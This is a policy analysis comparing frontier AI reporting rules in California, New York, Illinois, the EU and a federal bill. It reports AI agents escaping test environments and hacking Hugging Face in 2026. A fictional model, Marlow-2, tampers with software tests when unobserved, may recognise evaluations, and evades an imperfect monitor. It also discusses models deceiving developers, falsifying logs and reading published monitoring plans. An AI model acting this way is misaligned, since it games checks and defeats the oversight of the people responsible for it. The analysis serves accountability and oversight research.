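Delaney and colleagues propose a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The format has no legal force, and they deliberately included more than the law requires, though many of its items come from risk reports that Anthropic and other leading developers have already published. The report is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe.

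The standard covers autonomous misbehaviour, in which the model does harm without being told to, and rogue employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with the model. Either threat could lead to sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a bioweapon or large cyberattack, or a stolen copy of the weights. For each threat, the company assesses means, motive and opportunity, meaning whether the model or insider is capable of the harm, inclined to do it, and able to do it undetected.

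A company doesn't need a reassuring answer to all of these questions, but some answers will hold up longer than others. The argument that a model isn't capable enough is the most likely to fail as models improve. Arguments that a model lacks opportunity, for example because monitoring is good, hold up only if the company keeps testing its defences by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both means and opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since models sometimes pretend to have the goals their developers want.

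A new report is due when a company starts using a system riskier than anything it has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a training method that makes its goals harder to check. If the change undermines the previous safety case, the company should update the case within 14 days. Otherwise it reports quarterly, so that many small changes do not add up to a large one unnoticed.

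The outline below applies the standard to a fictional model, Marlow-2, which its developer has used internally for nine days. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the report | What the company states | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for reporting | Marlow-2 outperforms Marlow-1, the company's best public model, on long software tasks | Both models' scores on software and AI-research benchmarks; share of the company's real engineering tasks each can complete |
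| Uses and permissions | It writes and reviews research code; it cannot start training runs or read its own weights | Description of uses; list of permissions; share of its code that enters company systems without human review |
| Misbehaviour: means | It could probably write sabotage that a busy engineer would miss | Tests of hacking skill, of hidden reasoning, and of whether it underperforms on purpose |
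| Misbehaviour: motive | In 2,000 staged chances to break rules unobserved, it took 3, each time by tampering with a software test | Results of the staged tests; analysis of its internal workings; log of odd behaviour in real use |
| Misbehaviour: opportunity | A monitoring model flags 92% of planted sabotage and 1% of harmless code changes | Trials in which a model tries to defeat all the controls at once; break-in tests; past security incidents |
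| Insiders: means (confidential) | The helpful-only version gives biologists slightly more help than public models do | Controlled trial against public models; attempts to talk the standard version out of its refusals |
| Insiders: motive (confidential) | The company vets staff in high-risk roles; two broke security rules this quarter | Vetting procedure; record of violations; number of people flagged |
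| Insiders: opportunity (confidential) | 14 people can use the helpful-only version; 6 can copy the weights, each with a colleague's approval | Access counts; usage logs; break-in tests that assume an insider has a foreign state's help |
| Best counterargument | Marlow-2 may have recognised the staged tests and behaved well for that reason | Tests of whether it can tell an evaluation from real work |
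| Omissions | No new chemical-weapons trial | Last quarter's trial, and why it still applies |
| Conclusion | Internal use adds little risk beyond that of public models while the access limits remain | An argument connecting the lines above, with its uncertainties |

The monitoring line shows why the evidence column matters. Suppose Marlow-2 makes 40,000 code changes a week. Flagging 1% of harmless changes produces about 400 false alarms. If the company's reviewers have time to check only 250 alarms, chosen at random, they look at about 62.5% of them, and the chance of catching a given act of sabotage falls from 92% to

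0.92 × 0.625 = 57.5%

The motive line also looks different over a week of code changes. Three rule-breaking acts in 2,000 chances is a rate of 0.15%. If one code change in ten gives Marlow-2 a similar chance, it would have 4,000 chances a week and break the rules about six times. At a detection rate of 57.5%, two or three of those acts would go undetected. Tampering with a software test isn't a catastrophe, but a report that gave only the 92% figure would be accurate and quite misleading. The standard covers who reviews a monitor's output as well as how often the monitor is right, and an official reading the report should want to know how many reviewers there are.

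The conclusion compares Marlow-2 with public models because no company can show that a model poses zero risk. This makes the standard workable, but the baseline can drift, since each riskier model released to the public makes the next internal model look better by comparison. The standard also leaves out honest mistakes by a model working beyond its abilities, and theft by outside hackers unless an insider helps them. The stated reason for leaving out such theft is that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one.

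### Redaction, secrecy and delay

SB 53 lets a developer redact a document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the original for five years. In a compliant note, a company might explain that it cut two paragraphs on how it isolates the servers holding its weights, because an intruder could use that information.

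New York's redaction clause has almost the same wording. Neither requires the developer to send the state the unredacted version. New York's original bill would have let officials see unredacted safety protocols on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), but the clause in the amended Act only requires the developer to keep them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. But the bill also makes the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" a ground for redaction, which state laws do not. Read broadly, that could cover most of what an outside reader would want to know about safeguards. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge redactions in reports by independent verification organisations as overbroad, and the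 Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule. The bill's redaction clause for developers' own reports has no such procedure.

Internal-use summaries are confidential from the start, and California's annual public summary will cover incidents but not internal use, so the public won't see even aggregate information about it. New York's office has more discretion. It may share the summaries with other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure, and its annual report may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. New York's exemption for these summaries cites section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and a court would probably disregard it.

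The FRONTIER Act's permission to delay a report on a confidential deployment might matter for a model like Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic released the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Under the state laws, giving partners a model to use counts as deployment, so a public report is due immediately. Under the federal bill, the developer could send the report only to the Under Secretary for as long as security-related confidentiality terms bound everyone who received the model. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview anyway. But the provision has no time limit, so a model sold only to customers under such terms might never have a public report. A deadline that the Under Secretary could extend would protect the same secrets with less risk that the report is never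 published.

| Document | What the public sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report, California and New York | The full document, with redactions | The same published version |
| Internal-use summary, California and New York | Nothing | The summary, with access restricted |
| Framework and model report, EU Code | A summary, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full documents, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
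| Transparency report, FRONTIER Act (bill) | The report with redactions, possibly delayed | An unredacted copy |
| Internal-use summary, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Confidential submission | The summary; participating state attorneys general may also receive it |

### Do the exemptions empty the reports?

The charge that they do has some merit. Trade secrecy is loosely defined, the developer is the first to decide what it covers, and readers can't check the justification for redacting text they can't see. ZwillGen warns its clients that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. In California and New York, officials reading a redacted framework start with no more information than the public has. A state could seek a penalty for publishing a non-compliant document, but only if it first suspected the developer of hiding too much.

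Publishing too much detail is also dangerous. A description of who can access the model's weights, what the monitoring software looks for and how the company vets its staff could help someone steal the weights. Companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues raise a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI system might read its developer's published account of how the company monitors it. They propose splitting the report, so that officials receive the material on insiders in a confidential annex, while the company can summarise the material on misbehaviour publicly.

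That seems right, and it also shows where the state laws go wrong. As with military models, the case for secrecy is much weaker when the readers are cleared officials. Secrecy is still partly justified, because attackers would have good reason to break into an agency that held an account of every laboratory's weak points. But the AI Office already receives such accounts from the Code's signatories, and California has already agreed to guard internal-use summaries. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold test results, since a competitor can seldom learn how to build anything from a score. Marlow-2's developer could publish the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and the number of reviewers without revealing what the monitor looks for.

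More information may be lost through omission than through redaction. A redaction is visible and has to be justified, but a summary can leave out an awkward test without readers noticing, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain the omission as long as the summary isn't misleading. Delaney and colleagues would have companies explain why they left out any of the listed kinds of evidence, as the outline for Marlow-2 does with its chemical-weapons trial. A similar rule in the state laws would add a few sentences to each report without revealing any secrets.

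## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, but most events count only once they have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. The EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act, a bill now in Congress, also cover some events that hurt nobody. This difference mattered in the summer of 2026, when models from several developers got into outside computer systems during testing. California said its law did not require a report of the best-known case.

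### What counts as an incident

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois act repeat the list. The federal bill has the same four but drops the injury condition from two of them. The EU Code mostly defines incidents by the harm that results, regardless of how the model caused it.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code of Practice |
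|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes, same scale | Yes, and at far lower levels of harm |
| A developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always | If it leads to a listed harm or a serious breach |
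| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, without any injury, but only outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | If it leads to a listed harm or a serious breach |
| A model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or seriously harms health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Only if the event also fits a row above | Only if the event also fits a row above | Yes |

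The state definitions can produce odd results. Suppose a model escapes its operator's control and steers a warehouse robot into a worker, breaking his wrist. The developer must report this in all three states, because any bodily injury is enough. Now suppose the model attacks a group of banks and causes $900 million in damage without injuring anyone. Because the damage is below $1 billion, the developer must report the attack only if the model also deceived the developer.

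California's final amendments limited reportable weight theft and loss of control to cases involving death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary. New York's original RAISE bill defined a safety incident as one that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not the harm had happened. The state dropped this wider definition when it rewrote the Act to match California's.

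SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition of an incident. It counts weight theft that leads to property damage or loss, even if the model isn't a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose work involves the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

The EU list is broader but less precise. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The European Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not the separate duty on general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer therefore has to decide for itself how bad a security breach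 must be to count as "serious".

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| Regime | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
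| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as New York |
| EU Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | European AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
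| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation for each day it continues, all frontier developers |

The New York entries come from the state's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, confirms the Illinois penalties. For the EU, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two-day and five-day limits, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the 15-day limit and the starting point.

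When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer's staff see alarming logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and on Friday they confirm that an out-of-control model has injured someone. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the Illinois deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the confirmation. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and had until 20 March. New York's law has two starting points joined by "or" and doesn't specify which one controls. A company might claim the later one, but a court would probably reject that claim because it would leave the reasonable-belief test with little purpose.

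All three states and the federal bill set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In the states, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The federal bill names law enforcement as the recipient.

The states' 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses the danger. If thieves steal a model and are preparing to use it in an attack, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The same is true of a model that has escaped its developer's control. Unless the model has deceived its developer, the rule can require a warning only after the first injury. Under the federal bill, the theft or loss of control would count as an incident immediately, so the 24-hour rule could require a warning before anyone is hurt.

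State reports can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the forms in all three states, it also indicates whether the incident involved internal use. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but does not have to. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company following the EU Code must also cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in the incident, the root cause and any corrective action. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This follow-up makes the EU Code better for learning how to prevent another emergency, though New York's short deadline is better for responding to one.

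New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the new office to consider requiring further information after an incident. The office opened its online portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, as they can in California. This could help when the first person to notice a problem works for an organisation that a model has broken into.

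The penalties differ most for late reports. If a large developer reports ten days late for the first time, the maximum penalty is $1 million in each of the three states. Under the federal bill it could be $10 million, because each day counts as a separate violation.

Developers may also worry that a report will be used against them. In Illinois, reports go to two recipients, including the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

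### Stolen weights and an escaped model

Two hypothetical cases show how far the definitions differ. In the first, an outsider copies the weights of a frontier model, and nobody is hurt. In the second, a developer is testing a model's hacking skills when the model leaves the test environment and enters another company's server. Engineers stop it the same day, and again nobody is hurt. The table covers both cases, assuming that the federal bill has become law and that the developer learns what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

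| Regime | Weights stolen | Model enters an outside system |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report due | No report due, unless the model deceived its developer; then to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March |
| New York | No report due | Same exception; then to the state's new office by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Illinois | No report due | Same exception; then to the emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
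| EU Code | Report to the AI Office by 6 March | Report to the AI Office by 6 March, if the breach is serious |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Probably the same, as a loss of control |

The theft is plainly a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that has signed the EU Code must report it. A company that hasn't signed has more room to argue that it need not report, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists several kinds of harm but no security breaches. In the three states, the duty to report could arise months later if someone used the stolen model to injure a person. By then the thief might have made many copies, and the warning would come too late to be most useful to officials.

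The escape is harder to classify. The state laws exclude deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skills isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, the escape would qualify only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped through an unsecured route without deceiving anyone would not qualify. If it had also falsified its logs to hide where it had been, the developer would have to decide privately whether the risk had risen enough.

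The U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't define "loss of control". If the engineers could have stopped the model at any time but didn't notice what it was doing, they might say they never lost control. In the EU, a company might argue that a model still in testing isn't on the market yet, so the duties don't apply.

### The incidents of 2026

Several developers faced real versions of the second case in 2026. In the most prominent, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta were also involved in a series of incidents in which models accessed, or tried to access, external systems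 during testing. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that companies had disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents by December.

The public learned about these incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The *ASSURE Act* page (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), published three months later, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including that hack, met the threshold.

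Both positions make sense given the wording of the law. The accounts of the Hugging Face hack mention no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so deception is the only kind of incident that could apply. OpenAI knows best the details that determine whether the agents deceived it and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify doesn't have to explain why. And because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether a developer filed one as a precaution.

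Without its late amendments, SB 53 would have been more likely to cover the hack, because loss of control would have counted even if no one was injured. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom has defended his veto as the right decision at the time, but his administration now recommends some of what he vetoed.

### Proposals for wider reporting

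Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require developers to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous model capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* links the draft to the department's recent action against certain Anthropic models and notes that Moran has not yet specified a penalty. In both hypothetical cases, a report would probably be due by 8 March.

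Moran's draft is unusual in making a dangerous capability reportable even if nothing has gone wrong. This would cover capabilities discovered after a model's release, which the states' transparency rules miss. But like other rules based on capabilities, it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The proposal, by the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, included clear incident-reporting rules, mandatory monitoring for misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. The notice requirement would cover much of what had just happened to OpenAI. The company also promised to monitor its models' full activity and to create a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. The Next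 Web objects that large developers already do everything on the list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller ones. That objection is reasonable for testing and outside assessment, but less so for a notice, which a small company can write in an afternoon if it knows what its model did.

California moved next. Governor Newsom had issued an executive order convening four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results on 18 November. They include expanding incident reporting, requiring companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement cites dozens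 of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It doesn't set a new definition or deadline for incident reporting. In early December, Newsom said he would issue another order to speed up the administrative work that the resulting bills would require.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan filled in some of the details on 7 December, when she introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1). Her office says the bill would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have one hour to tell an authority. Under the 24-hour rule, the report on the escaped model in the second case would be due by 9 a.m. on 2 March. California's current law, if it applied at all, would allow two more weeks. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency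 Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

AB 1 would also change who must report and what counts as a catastrophic risk. It would define large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover the laboratory with $30 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending that is exempt from most of SB 53. The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. No injury was reported in the Hugging Face incident, so the bill would have required a report because of its wider definition of an incident, not the lower threshold.

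AB 1 is one of 21 AI measures that lawmakers introduced on the first day of the new session, and it can't advance until the legislature returns in January. Newsom is in his final weeks as governor, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

### Near misses and over-reporting

The case for a wide definition is that catastrophes are rare and near misses are much more common. Officials who hear only about injuries will learn little until a catastrophe has begun. An escape that harms nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that harms people, because the difference may be luck. One complaint about public databases of AI accidents was that they left out near misses, and the state laws now leave out most of them too.

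The argument against broad reporting rules is that developers would send officials too many reports to read. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers any unauthorised access to model weights. If an engineer opened a file the day after her permission expired, her employer could have 72 hours to report it or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A sensible lawyer would advise the company to report everything, and the Commerce Department would then have to find the real theft among hundreds of reports of lapsed permissions.

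A near miss by a model is even harder to define. Marlow-2, the fictional internal model described earlier, broke the rules about six times a week by tampering with software tests, and its developer caught about 57.5% of these acts. If each one were reportable, the developer would file about

6 × 0.575 × 52 ≈ 179 reports a year

for one model. If it hired enough reviewers to check every alarm, it would catch 92% and file about 287. The model would be no more dangerous, and the company would be safer, but its record would look 60% worse. Officials who judged developers by their number of reports would be punishing the ones who looked hardest.

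The evidence so far suggests that the risk of over-reporting is manageable for escapes. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, and a state office could read that many short reports. The true number may be higher, and it will probably grow as companies use more agents, but it would have to rise a lot before reading the reports became the main difficulty. The Marlow-2 figures show that over-reporting would be harder to manage for test tampering.

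A good definition of a reportable incident would use events that a developer can recognise without predicting a catastrophe. It is usually a matter of fact whether a model entered a computer that its developer had no permission to use, or whether someone copied the weights. Either event could require a report within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is a worse test, because the company would have to make a difficult forecast and has an interest in the result. Large developers could report failed escapes and minor rule-breaking as totals, with a few examples, in the internal-use summaries they already send every three months. Officials would still see the pattern without having to open a file on each incident.

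Even a good definition works only if developers look for incidents, because in every regime the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of one. The EU Code requires companies to search media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other developers a clear way to report incidents. The state laws require a large developer to describe how it identifies incidents but set no minimum standard for how it does so. If legislators widen the definition without setting such a standard, a company could reduce its reporting duties by monitoring its models less.

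## Do mandatory reports tell governments more than voluntary disclosure did?

SB 53 requires developers to send California reports they never had to send before, especially about the models they run internally. Only the state and the companies know how informative those reports are, because the law keeps them confidential. The public evidence is mixed. Safety frameworks and transparency reports are now subject to deadlines and penalties. But the best-known incidents of 2026 became public mainly because companies announced them, and California's attorney general then used a subpoena to learn more about OpenAI's.

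### What developers promised

Before 2026, governments in the United States relied mostly on companies' promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would publish reports on the capabilities and limits of every significant new model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

Companies did not always publish their reports on individual models on time. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. While a report was missing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had skipped its tests or just hadn't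 published the results.

SB 53 addresses the delays by requiring a transparency report by release day. It deals less well with OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing, because developers still decide which changes need a new report.

### How raters scored the frameworks

The most detailed test of the voluntary frameworks came just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which were based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The raters worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

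Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose there were only two companies and two equally weighted criteria. If one company scored 75% and 0%, and the other 25% and 50%, each would average 37.5%, but the ceiling would be

(75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%

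The median company could have tripled its score, to 54%, just by copying commitments that competitors had already made. This makes it hard to argue that stronger promises were impractical.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
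| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can adopt practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Risk analysis looks harder, since even the best commitments reached only 39%.

The most important finding for a reporting law is that the companies' promises were vague. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. None scored 25% or higher on stating how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against competitors', so standards could fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. In February 2026, after the study, Anthropic dropped a pledge to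 hold back training unless it could first show that its safeguards were adequate, though it also promised regular public risk reports.

These scores cover only documents, so they don't show whether a company kept its promises or took precautions it never wrote down. The benchmark is also based partly on SaferAI's own earlier work, and it sets a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A score of 18% is therefore a poor measure of how safe a company is. The simpler findings are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a framework gives internal auditors a role.

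The study concludes that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. Such documents became enforceable under SB 53 within weeks, but according to the study, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Scoring the frameworks again on the same criteria would be a fairly good test of whether the law has improved them.

### The first year of SB 53

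At first it was unclear which companies SB 53 covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Other companies may well have qualified, but companies rarely publish their training compute and SB 53 doesn't require them to register. Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, so its officials will at least know which companies' reports to expect.

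Some companies published frameworks before the question was settled. Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its older safety policy as voluntary. Separating the two has a drawback for the public, because a company can put its firmest promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them is less likely to bring a penalty, and promise less in the legally required one.

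The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little more than that a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

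Under a voluntary system, OpenAI could have ignored an outsider's accusation that the release broke a promise, but under SB 53 the same accusation could lead to a fine. The outcome, however, depends on how a court reads a sentence that OpenAI wrote, which adds to the incentive to write vaguely.

Outsiders know much less about what reached the state. They can't tell how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, how many developers send internal-use summaries, or whether any of them missed a deadline. They also can't tell whether a summary included a warning about the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents later used against Hugging Face. According to CalMatters (2025), the state can share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but may redact them first. The first public summary, due from 1 January 2027, will cover only some of this. With so few developers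 covered, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

Officials' actions after the Hugging Face hack suggest that they lacked information they wanted. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes how Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more detail on its models' security and risks. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, sent OpenAI a letter demanding information, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Bonta sued the company in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the attack.

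None of this proves the confidential reports were useless. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, and a prosecutor preparing a case would want original records regardless of what the summaries contained. But a subpoena helps only after officials know something has happened, and in this case they knew because OpenAI had disclosed it publicly.

Lawmakers held an oversight hearing on the law's outcomes on 27 October and questioned executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the lawmakers promised a package of new bills. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that testified, later told a CalMatters reporter, "SB 53 may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe."

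*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, judges SB 53 by a different standard: how well it produces evidence for later policy. Singer and colleagues argue that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait, so in the meantime they should make companies disclose what they know. By that standard, the law is a first step with large gaps. California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to make basic choices about implementation, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Officials still faced these choices ten months after the law took effect, which is a reason not to judge it too firmly on its first year.

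### Penalties for false reports

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a materially false statement is small for a company with billions in revenue, and it works only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check them. It still predicts little deliberate deception, because the law creates a written record, and a company that lied in it could be confronted with it after an accident or a leak. That reasoning seems right for plain lies but is less persuasive for omissions, because a summary that leaves out a worrying test contains no claim about it that could later be contradicted.

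### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen the missing test can fill that gap. SB 53 protects some of these employees, and how much it protects them depends on their job and what they report.

| Who reports | A breach of SB 53, such as a false statement | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected, if the danger is specific and substantial |
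| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

The table follows LawAI's reading. Employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause for their belief and report it to a suitable recipient, such as the attorney general or a manager, but not the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter.

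Legislators narrowed these protections in September 2025, in the last days before the vote. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press compared the final law with federal whistleblower rules for aviation, cars and railways and found it weaker on every measure. The rules for all three industries protect contractors and let workers report a hazard before anyone is hurt. SB 53 also lets safety staff report a danger in advance, although the newspaper lists it as giving no protection before harm occurs. But they must reasonably believe the danger reaches the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Few engineers could make that estimate with confidence, and this rule would not protect one who expected 40 deaths.

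Companies had a reason to want the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that broad protections could be used unfairly and expose trade secrets. That worry would be stronger if the law protected people who went to reporters. A contractor seems unlikely to expose trade secrets by speaking to the attorney general, whose copy of a safety employee's report is exempt from public-records requests.

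Excluding contractors from whistleblower protections matters a great deal for risk reports, because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. Suppose a contractor measures how much a model helps with a pathogen, then sees a lower figure in the company's transparency report. She is one of the few people who can prove that the report is false, but the company could end her contract for saying so.

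The fines for retaliation are also small. The state's labour commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. An employee can sue for more, but Tech Policy Press expects the litigation to be long and expensive because the law is unclear about remedies.

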